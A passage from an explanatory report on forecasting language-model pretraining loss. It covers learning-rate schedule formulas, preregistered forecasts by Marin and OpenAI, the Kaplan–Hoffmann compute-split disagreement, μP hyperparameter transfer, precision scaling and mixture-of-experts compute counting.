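Sₖ(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, so S₁ again covers the whole run, including warmup. The term in round brackets is how much the rate fell at step k, and it sets the size of the eventual gain. The term in square brackets starts near zero just after the cut and rises towards one as training continues. LD(t) adds up the gains from all cuts so far. The formula has seven constants, but every point on a loss curve helps to fit them, so three short runs are enough.

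Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to three runs of 16,000 to 24,000 steps, one each with a constant, cosine and two-stage learning-rate schedule. They tested it on constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps, on two WSD schedules and on two-stage schedules with different cuts. The earlier formula was given the same tests, so the two can be compared directly.

| Model parameters | Average error, Tissue et al. | Average error, Luo et al. | Worst error, Tissue et al. | Worst error, Luo et al. |
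|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.22% | 0.13% | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.25% | 0.19% | 1.00% | 0.70% |

Both formulas are close to the accuracy limit set by random variation between runs. Three runs of the smallest model that differed only in random seed had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats, and the newer formula's average error for that model was 0.004 nats.

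The advantage over ordinary scaling laws is larger. For a cosine run of 128,000 steps, Luo and colleagues compared their formula, fitted to the full loss curves of two 24,000-step runs, with a Chinchilla-style law fitted to the final losses of six runs of up to 72,000 steps. Their formula had less than a third of the error, and the runs used to fit it took about a fifth of the compute.

Luo and colleagues also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. This is a demanding test, because such a search tends to favor schedules whose loss the formula underestimates. The result resembled a WSD schedule, although the formula had not been fitted to any, and in real runs its loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than that of cosine schedules. The same search with Tissue and colleagues' formula produces a degenerate schedule that performs worse. Luo and colleagues' predictions did drift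 slightly for very long runs and high peak learning rates.

### Does the drop depend on model size?

These tests mostly predict longer runs of the same model. To forecast a larger model from smaller ones, developers also need to know whether annealing helps large models more. If annealing lowered loss by the same percentage at every size, they could skip it in the small runs and correct the forecast afterwards. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) takes this shortcut for models that generate text by filling in masked or corrupted tokens. Annealing lowered their loss by 2.45%, with little variation, and left the best batch size and learning rate almost unchanged.

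For ordinary language models, Tissue and colleagues found that the drop in loss from annealing grew with model size, and they multiplied S₂ by a power of the number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which covers models trained on text and images together, found that the gain from annealing grew with model size for ordinary text but was about the same at every size for image captions. A constant correction therefore needs checking on the data in question. A 2.45% change at Chinchilla's loss is about 0.05 nats, which under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants is equivalent to about an eightfold change in compute.

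### Training part of the target model

Developers can also start the target run itself and forecast from its first part. Choshen and colleagues tested this with the Chinchilla formula. All checkpoints of one model have the same number of parameters, so the size penalty A/N^α is constant and merges with the floor, leaving only the effect of more text to extrapolate. They found that the final loss is generally predictable from about a third of the way through the run, and they recommend training the target for 30% of its run if the budget allows.

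They treated the effect of the learning-rate schedule as negligible. That is defensible when errors of a few percent are acceptable, since the whole annealing drop in the example above is only 2.4% of the loss. To forecast the loss to within a few tenths of a percent, a team would have to combine partial training with one of the formulas that include the learning rate.

Partial training also takes a lot of compute. For Chinchilla, 30% of the run would have used about 14 times as much compute as the largest run that Epoch AI recovered from its ladder. That compute isn't wasted if the run continues, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to finish a run than for choosing which model to train.

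*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* uses a related method that does not assume a particular law. It fits several types of falling curve, such as exponentials and power laws, to the first part of a run, uses each to predict the loss at the final step, and compares their errors. The runs continue training existing models on data mixes that include mathematics, and the forecasts are for loss on held-out mathematical text.

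### Predicting a curve before the run starts

The neural predictor in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* forecasts a run's loss without using any losses from that run. It is a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, retrained on the logs of 3,225 runs from two open projects. Its input covers the new model's dimensions, the amount of training text, the optimizer, the batch size, and the peak and final learning rates. It predicts the final loss as a correction to a fitted Chinchilla formula, an approach that improved its forecasts for larger models. A second version predicts the loss at any chosen step, so querying it repeatedly gives the full loss curve.

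All the training logs came from models with fewer than 430 million parameters. On larger models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, the average error in the final loss was 0.017 nats in one project and 0.022 in the other. Over the whole curve, the average errors were 0.036 and 0.042. These errors are several times larger than Luo and colleagues', but the tasks differ, because Luo and colleagues fit their formula anew to runs of each model. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, came close to the neural network on the full curves, with errors of 0.039 and 0.047.

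The predictor's data cover only two mixtures of training text and no mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Its results are evidence that the shape of a loss curve can be learned from other people's runs, at scales far below those of the largest models.

### Checking a live run against its forecast

Once training has started, a team can plot the actual loss over the predicted curve and investigate any gap larger than the forecast's own error. With errors like those of the two formulas above, a persistent gap of 0.02 nats would be worth investigating, but one of 0.003 would not. The predicted curve has to account for the learning-rate schedule. Otherwise a healthy run will appear to beat its forecast during annealing, and the normal drop in loss could hide a fault that raises the loss by a similar amount.

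Marin's detailed published log of a 32-billion-parameter model shows what such gaps can mean. The log has no fitted forecast to compare against, so the team judged the run by its earlier course, its loss on held-out text, and their experience with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on nearly the same recipe.

The first problem was spikes in the loss, which were more frequent than in the smaller model. The loss recovered quickly each time, and several outside researchers thought the spikes were acceptable. The team limited the size of updates more tightly and later skipped the most extreme ones, which reduced the spikes but did not stop them. At 80,000 steps the run became unstable. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state helped for only a few thousand steps, and a different optimizer also failed. The team then added a step that rescales some of the values inside the network's attention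 layers and continued from the saved parameters. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and showed no more spikes.

The second problem came near step 190,000, when the learning rate had almost finished decaying. The training loss shifted abruptly to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. A damaged model would have done worse on both, so the team suspected the data. The data mix had not changed, but the program that shuffled it used a simple arithmetic rule that could put related passages close together. Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last 32,000 steps with a better shuffle. The shift disappeared, and the held-out losses improved. The repeated steps covered about 1.1 trillion tokens, a sixth of the finished model's training.

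The restart also fixed a fault that had not shown up in the loss curves. The training text had accidentally included questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Marin noticed only because the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on that test. The score was low because the model had learned the questions in a different format from the one the test used.

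## How accurate have loss forecasts been?

The best evidence of accuracy comes from forecasts that developers publish before the target run ends, because they can no longer change the formula or drop a forecast that turns out badly. The choice of formula matters because fits that match a ladder about equally well can give very different forecasts. A forecast announced only after the run is weaker evidence, even if the team wrote it down earlier, since outsiders see only what the developer chooses to announce. In a retrospective test, researchers fit a law to small models and check it against larger ones they have already trained. They can see the answer while choosing their method, but such tests cover many more models.

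### Converting a loss error into compute

Forecasters usually report errors as a percentage of the loss, which makes them look small. Converting them into compute equivalents shows how much they matter. On the curve L(C) = E + k·C^(−γ), suppose a model reaches loss L with compute C, while its forecast was lower by δ. Meeting the forecast would take a larger compute C′ that satisfies

E + k·C′^(−γ) = L − δ

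Moving E to the right-hand side and dividing k·C^(−γ) = L − E by the result gives

C′/C = [(L − E)/(L − E − δ)]^(1/γ)

The error is compared with the reducible loss, L − E, which is a small part of the total loss at large scale. The ratio is then raised to the power 1/γ, which is 6.5 for the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper and 5.6 for the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

With the printed constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.94, of which 0.247 is reducible. A 1% error in the loss is 0.0194 nats, or about 8% of the reducible loss. By the formula, that error corresponds to a factor of (0.247/0.227)^6.5, or about 1.7, in compute. With the refitted constants, the loss is 1.97, of which only 0.157 is reducible, and a 1% error corresponds to a factor of 2.1 in compute.

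| Error in loss at Chinchilla's scale | Compute factor, printed constants | Compute factor, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| 0.5% | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 4% | 12 | 51 |

The compute factors grow much faster than the loss errors. A forecast that is too low by more than about 8% under the refit, or 13% under the printed constants, has no compute equivalent because it is below the loss floor.

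The size of the model matters as well. Larger models have less reducible loss left, so the same percentage error corresponds to more compute.

| Parameters and tokens | Compute factor for a 1% error, printed constants | Compute factor for a 1% error, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 700 billion and 14 trillion | 2.8 | 6.0 |

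A forecasting method with a constant 1% error therefore becomes less informative as models grow. The conversion also depends on E, which small runs estimate poorly, so the gap between the two columns is a fair indication of how rough the conversion is. These factors are only a guide for recipes with different data and tokenizers.

### Forecasts published before the run

The clearest public record comes from Marin. According to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), the team publishes forecasts before its big runs and then streams the results live, so anyone watching could see a bad miss.

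The most accurate of these forecasts was for the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, using about 10²³ operations. Marin predicted its final loss to within 0.2% from runs that used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one three-hundredth as much compute. These runs included badly balanced models, which help to show how best to split compute between parameters and tokens. One model at the 3 × 10²⁰ budget, documented in Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, had about one training token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest model.

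If Delphi's loss curve resembles Chinchilla's, an error of 0.2% at 10²³ operations equals the change in loss from using only 8% to 11% more compute. The error is also small compared with the improvement the forecast had to predict. On the two Chinchilla curves, multiplying compute by 300 to reach that scale lowers the loss by about 0.38 to 0.45 nats, and the forecast's error was at most about 0.004 nats, or 1% of that drop.

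Some of the accuracy could be luck. Choshen and colleagues allow for random variation of up to 3.5%, far more than Delphi's error, although Luo and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that results from a well-controlled recipe can vary much less. Marin trained several copies of its larger models, at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, with different seeds. Anyone can use the released copies to measure how much chance affects the results at those scales.

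The next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. It trained on a trillion tokens, again using about 10²³ operations. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) reports that the team preregistered a loss of 2.252 about a month earlier and that the finished model's loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the final loss within 1% of the prediction, or between about 2.23 and 2.25.

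On the Chinchilla curves, a 1% difference in loss at this scale corresponds to a 1.5- to 1.7-fold difference in compute. According to Hall, the model's recipe gives a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the Delphi recipe, and 3.6 times on the actual hardware. A forecast with an error of up to 1% can confirm a gain of that size, but it can't reliably distinguish two recipes that differ by 30% in efficiency, which is the sort of choice developers often face. The direction of the error also matters, because a lower loss than expected is welcome to a developer, but anyone using the forecast as a safety warning would have underestimated the model.

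A third model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, close to the other two models, but used far more text per active parameter. Dial reports that Snowball also came within 1% of its loss target and that neither mixture-of-experts run had any loss spikes. During the run, the team changed Snowball's data mix and lengthened its context (the amount of text it processes at once). The mix contained more code than the 129-billion-parameter model's, and code is easier to predict, so Dial warns against comparing the two models' losses directly.

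These three runs all used about the same amount of compute. Marin then trained a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, the run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 25 times as many as each earlier run. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the nonprofit Open Athena announced a public prediction of the finished model's score on Paloma, which measures how well models predict held-out texts of different kinds. The prediction again came from runs 300 times smaller. In early September 2026, a couple of weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was in line with the team's predictions. Training finished on November 5.

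This run is a less clean test than Delphi because the team changed the data mix in two stages and extended the context from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Open Athena had expected such changes and called its forecast a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training. Only a score worse than predicted would clearly count against that forecast. A better score is consistent with it, but could come from a curve that was too pessimistic, the later improvements or both.

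Marin also chooses designs that are easy to forecast. Dial says the two earlier mixture-of-experts runs gave the team evidence of stability, which it would have lost by departing far from their architecture. A new feature therefore had to offer a larger advantage. The team spent the month before launch looking for faults that a scaling law would not predict. For example, a numerical error made the size of the final layer's parameters collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. A short ladder of successful runs could easily miss a fault that rare.

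Another test showed that the margin of stability can be narrow. With the planned learning rate for the layer that turns tokens into numbers, the largest spike in that layer's updates was about 6 times the typical size. Raising the rate by 20% gave spikes of about 60 times the typical size, and raising it by 40% gave spikes of about 700 times. The team fixed this by using a different optimizer for that layer. Marin's results therefore show how accurate forecasts can be for a conservative, heavily tested recipe, but they are weaker evidence about designs that change a lot between generations.

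### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated much further, since the largest model in the fit used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company fitted a power law to the smaller models' losses on its internal codebase, a large body of code that none of them had been trained on. OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute.

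GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve, and OpenAI described the prediction as accurate. But OpenAI published only a chart, without numbers for the forecast or the final loss. The chart's vertical axis spans several bits per word, so a 1% error would be too small to see. At Chinchilla's scale, lowering loss by 1% takes about twice the compute. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method, and gave the compute of each smaller model only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders therefore cannot refit the curve or check how much the forecast depended on its loss floor.

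The forecast still deserves some weight, because the error could easily have been visible over a 10,000-fold increase in compute if the curve had ignored the floor or the recipe had stopped working at larger scales. OpenAI made the forecast before it knew the outcome, although the public learned of it only afterwards. The chart supports the claim that the loss followed a predictable trend over that range, with an error too small to see and too uncertain to convert into an equivalent difference in compute.

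In April 2025, members of the team behind GPT-4.5 discussed its pretraining in a recorded conversation. One of them said the GPT approach has two defining features: developers can predict how the loss on unseen text will fall with scale, and a lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to specify. By the company's convention, each whole number in a GPT model's name stands for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number is about tenfold. The speakers gave no forecast figure for GPT-4.5 and did not say how large any error was.

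The OpenAI team said it measured the loss on private code because public text may resemble something in the training data even when developers hold it out. It considered OpenAI's internal code its best held-out set. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, describes loss on such sets as the team's core measure, ahead of public benchmarks.

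The conversation also shows how much work it takes to keep a run on its expected path. OpenAI did several very large trial runs before the main one. During training, the team often saw worrying signs in the loss curves and other measurements, about half of which turned out to be harmless. One fault, which came from a rarely used version of a basic summing operation, caused a crash only once every hundred to thousand steps. The team traced it even though its rarity made it tempting to ignore. A scaling law fitted to runs without such faults would not have included its effects.

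The team also warned about data, saying that compute no longer limited the best models OpenAI could produce and that the next gains would come from learning more from the same text, perhaps 10% or 20% at a time. This weakens any forecast based on compute alone, because the usual curve assumes that the amount of text grows with the model.

OpenAI later published its measured losses for both models in its November 2026 record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) interprets that record as showing that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 in pretraining because it was larger, at a time when most of the company's other progress came from post-training. The measured losses do not show how close OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.5 was.

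### Tests on models already trained

Retrospective tests can cover situations that developers rarely include in public forecasts. In 2024, researchers trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They were especially interested in over-training, which means training a model on much more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute used. An over-trained model takes more compute to train than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but it has fewer parameters, so it takes less compute to run.

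The researchers fitted scaling laws that allowed for both model size and the degree of over-training. They used these laws to predict the held-out loss of two large runs:

| Target model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 900 billion | about 640 | 7.6 × 10²¹ |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 138 billion | 20 | 5.7 × 10²¹ |

Each prediction relied on experiments that used 300 times less compute than the target model. For the second model, that is about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a model with 400 million parameters on 8 billion tokens.

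The two targets test different parts of a scaling law. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the over-trained model's reducible loss would include about 0.32 nats from its limited size and only 0.09 from its limited text, while the balanced model would have about 0.18 nats from each. A law can predict balanced models well while dividing the loss wrongly between the two penalties, because errors in one can cancel errors in the other. An over-trained target exposes that mistake and is also closer to how Marin trained Snowball, with about 5,000 tokens per active parameter.

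Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for a stable relationship between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another. An ordinary scaling law applies only to the mix of text used to fit it, so a team that changes its data would normally need a new ladder of training runs. The researchers checked their fitted trends against models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and report that the losses followed predictable trends. This supports reusing old results when the data change, though the extrapolation was modest and the models were small.

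For a model with a billion parameters, the typical 4% error that Choshen and colleagues found is equivalent to slightly more than doubling compute, a far smaller factor than at Chinchilla's scale. The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues was much more accurate, with average errors of 0.5% to 0.9% on larger or longer runs. At Chinchilla's scale, errors of that size would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.3 to 2. The failed forecasts for OPT's 175-billion-parameter model can't be converted to compute because they missed by more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under either set of constants.

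## What must be held fixed for a loss forecast to hold?

A scaling law describes one recipe at many scales. If anything besides scale differs between runs in the ladder, or between the ladder and the target run, the fitted curve mixes the effect of that difference with the effect of scale, and the forecast will usually miss. Marin's forecasts were close partly because it changed its recipe as little as possible. The best-documented failure is the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues, who gave developers very different advice about how to scale up a model.

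### The Kaplan–Hoffmann disagreement

Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both studied how to split a compute budget between model size and training text. Kaplan's team found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.88, or 0.73 after they corrected for batch size. Hoffmann's team found a power of 0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model under an exponent of 0.73 is 5.4 times larger and trains on 1.9 times as much text. Under an exponent of 0.5, model size and training text each increase by a factor of 3.2.

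The gap widens with extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted rule is

N = 1.3 billion × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73

Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations could instead train a model of about 820 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla was about a twelfth of that size and trained on about 12 times as much text. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the larger model would reach a loss of 2.04 and Chinchilla 1.97. A model with a better balance between size and training data could reach 2.04 with about 15% of the compute.

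Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the causes by experiment. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web-text datasets, in more than 900 runs. They started from a close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and corrected it step by step.

| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb text | Exponent, OpenWebText2 text |
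|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Match warmup to model size | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The largest step came from how compute was counted. A model's last layer, the head, turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the head out of their compute count. Doubling a model's width doubles the head's compute but roughly quadruples that of the other layers, so the omission matters much more for small models. It understated compute by about 90% for the smallest models in Porian and colleagues' range and by about 10% for the largest. Because small models seemed to use less compute than they did, the best model size at low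 budgets looked too small and seemed to grow too fast with compute.

Warmup had a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, 3,000 steps or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models would have done best with fewer tokens than that, so their learning rate never reached its peak. The only way to get past warmup was to train a smaller model on more text. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

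The fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens caused the remaining distortion. A model with 5 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter would finish training in about 190 steps, probably too few to learn well. Smaller batches solved this, but only after Porian and colleagues also adjusted how long the optimizer averages over past steps, because small batches give noisier updates. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay explained the disagreement, but decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row is 0.5 without it.

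These faults affect the loss forecast as well as the split. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets but barely changed it at the largest. A power law with a floor extrapolated well when fitted to the tuned runs but badly when fitted to the others. To check the tuned curve, Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest compute budget in their grid, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend.

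The first and last set-ups nevertheless gave almost the same curve of loss against compute. Bad tuning made the losses too high, leaving the head out of the count made the compute too low, and the two errors happened to cancel. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that a ladder is sound.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the way parameters are counted can change a fitted scaling exponent. It used the Chinchilla formula, rather than training runs, to generate losses for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, then left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of the count. The fitted exponent was close to 0.73, although the formula's own exponent is near 0.5.

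In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable law for the loss. This is compatible with the findings of Porian and colleagues, who measured the best split of compute, which is far more sensitive to small errors than the loss is. A team that only wants a loss forecast can use any sensible count, provided it uses the same one for the ladder and the target.

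### Settings that must change with size

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Their best values depend on model size, so developers must adjust them for each size even when the rest of the training recipe stays fixed.

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues explain why with a very small network. It multiplies its input x by n weights U₁ … Uₙ and combines the results with n more weights V₁ … Vₙ, so its output is

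(V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ)·x

The network's width is n. Usually, each U starts at a size of about 1 and each V at about 1/√n, with random signs. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the output starts at about the size of x at any width.

One training step at a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V, where θ depends on the error. This adds the term θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²)·x to the output. Squares cannot cancel, so the sum is about n, the network's width. The same step therefore changes the output of a network 32 times wider about 32 times as much, and the wider network needs a lower learning rate to keep training stable.

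Maximal update parametrization, or μP, rescales each layer's starting values and learning rate so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at every width. In the example, V starts at about 1/n and its learning rate is n times smaller, while the learning rate of U is n times larger. The sum of squares is still about n, but it is now multiplied by 1/n.

The rules are slightly different for Adam, the family of optimizers most common in language modelling. The learning rates of the hidden and output layers are inversely proportional to width, while the input layer's learning rate stays the same. The output layer starts with smaller weights. The attention layers, which compare vectors to decide which earlier tokens matter, divide each comparison by the number of entries in each vector instead of the square root of that number.

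Yang and colleagues showed the failure on image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. Under the usual set-up, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold across these widths. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, and sometimes made training diverge. Under μP, one learning rate was best at every width. They then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run.

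Theory supports the method for changes in width, but Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence for changes in depth, batch size and training length. The method does not transfer settings for dropout or weight decay, which discourage a model from memorising its data. A team must also rescale all the affected settings, because wide models with only the learning rate corrected performed worse than their μP counterparts.

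### How a badly tuned rung bends the curve

The invented curve L = 1 + C^(−0.1) shows what bad tuning does to a forecast. Suppose the ladder has three runs, at compute of 1, 10 and 100, and bad tuning raises the loss of one of them by 0.05. A law with a floor, fitted exactly through the three points, gives these results:

| Compute | True loss | Smallest run badly tuned | Largest run badly tuned |
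|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.050 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 1.794 | 1.794 | 1.794 |
| 100 | 1.631 | 1.631 | 1.681 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 1.501 | 1.527 | 1.618 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.251 | 1.390 | 1.555 |
| Unlimited (floor) | 1.000 | 1.342 | 1.542 |

An error in the smallest run makes the early part of the curve too steep, so the fitted curve flattens towards a loss floor that is too high. The forecast is even worse when the largest run is badly tuned, which happens if a team reuses a small model's learning rate for larger models. Training models at more sizes would reduce both effects, but only if their tuning errors were independent. Errors from a reused learning rate are not independent, because they grow steadily with model size.

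Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning small models need before a scaling law fitted to them can predict the loss of a larger one. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 million and 134 million, and tested them on one with 268 million. At each size they trained many models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and kept the best. With four models per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256.

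Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Four tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding such a setting for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A team that spends equal tuning effort on every model size will leave the smallest models' losses too high, as in the third column of the table.

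Tuning small models takes relatively little compute. If model size and training text increase in proportion, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues recommend searching hyperparameters extensively on the smallest models and adjusting them only slightly on the largest. However, when they repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, their estimates of E, the loss floor, varied widely. Good tuning makes a short extrapolation reliable but leaves E uncertain.

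Teams that do not use μP can fit formulas for the best settings as a function of size, as Porian et al. and Videau et al. did. They can also use the neural predictor in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, which takes the settings as input. Its average error was over 40% lower than the Chinchilla formula's on one of two sets of public training logs and over 20% lower on the other.

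### Optimizer, batch size and warmup

A change of optimizer can alter the slope of the scaling curve as well as its height, and a short ladder of training runs may not show whether the slope has changed. The main recent example is Muon, an alternative to the standard optimizer, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each, using models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's exponent was larger than AdamW's for model size (0.186 against 0.156) and smaller for the amount of training text (0.207 against 0.280).

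At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants predict that Muon's loss will be 0.016 nats lower than AdamW's at 1.2 billion parameters but 0.002 nats higher at 7 billion. That 0.002-nat difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit, 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. The predicted reversal also depends on the fitted loss floors, 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon, although the floors should be the same because both sets of models were trained on the same text.

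Other measurements of Muon's advantage over AdamW vary. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) collects some results in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute at very large scale, and others in which its speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. If Muon does improve the scaling exponent, a forecast for a Muon run from an AdamW ladder will be too pessimistic, and increasingly so as the target grows. Training the whole ladder with the target's optimizer is safer.

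Batch size is harder to control because hardware limits the choice. A large cluster needs a large batch to keep its processors busy, so the target run may have to use a batch that would be far too big for the small models. A developer can tune the batch size for each rung, then train one of the larger rungs with a batch that is too large by the same proportion as the target run's, to measure how much the loss rises. For warmup, Porian and colleagues check that each model's best token count is several times its warmup length. After their correction, the ratio was always at least five.

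### Numerical precision

A ladder trained in one number format can give the wrong forecast for a run trained in another. The format sets how many bits store each parameter. Fewer bits make training cheaper, and developers have been moving from 16-bit numbers towards 8-bit ones.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models with between 3 and 16 bits and found that lower precision acts like a loss of parameters. They keep the Chinchilla formula but replace N with an effective number:

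N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/s))³

P is the number of bits, and s is a fitted constant for how sensitive the model is to rounding. The bracket is cubed because rounding affects three parts of the model: its weights, the values passed between layers, and the values stored for attention. At 16 bits the bracket is close to 1, so the effective number of parameters barely drops. As P approaches zero, so does the effective number of parameters.

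Suppose a developer fits the law to 16-bit runs, but the target run uses a number format that cuts its effective parameters to a quarter. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, Chinchilla's size penalty would rise from 0.08 to 0.13 nats. The forecast would be 0.05 nats too low, an error equivalent to about a fivefold difference in compute.

Training cost falls roughly in proportion to the number of bits, so some loss of precision is worth accepting. Kumar and colleagues estimate that 7 to 8 bits is best. The trend held when they tested it on models with 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters and formats from 4 to 32 bits, though their predicted losses were slightly too high because they had fitted the law to integer formats and tested it on floating-point ones.

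Researchers disagree about whether low-precision training reduces the effective amount of data or the effective model size. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that rounding errors proportional to the size of each number reduce the effective amount of data but not the effective model size. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective parameter count for models trained with very few bits. The difference affects extrapolation because the two penalties shrink at different rates. Until researchers settle the question, it is better to forecast from a series of smaller runs in the target run's number format than from a correction formula.

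Developers also often round a model's weights after training to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding increases the loss more when the model was trained on more tokens per parameter. Past some point, extra training text makes the rounded model worse. A forecast of the loss at the end of training therefore does not apply to a heavily rounded version of the model, especially if the model is small and was trained on a lot of text.

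### Architecture and mixture-of-experts models

The rule C ≈ 6ND fits only dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) therefore calculates training compute by multiplying the number of tokens by the operations the model performs on each one. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) uses the same measure to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. Counting every parameter would overstate the training compute of Marin's 129-billion-parameter model about eightfold.

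A loss forecast can fail if the training runs behind it hold the wrong things constant. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes how Clark and colleagues (2022) varied the model size and the number of experts but kept the amount of training text fixed. They concluded that the benefit of experts fades as models grow. Later researchers also varied the amount of text and the size of each expert, and found that mixture-of-experts models could consistently beat dense ones. The apparent limit in the earlier study came from training on too little text. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports over 100 runs that follow the later design, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters trained on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens.

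Comparisons of fitted curves can mislead even when the architectures differ only modestly. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalize their internal values, keeping them in a steady range, either before each block of the network ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm was better at every size near those tested. When they fitted each design with its own loss floor, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win, but with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. A shared floor is the more reasonable assumption because both designs learn from the same text, and it removes a large source of noise.

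### Methods whose benefit grows with compute

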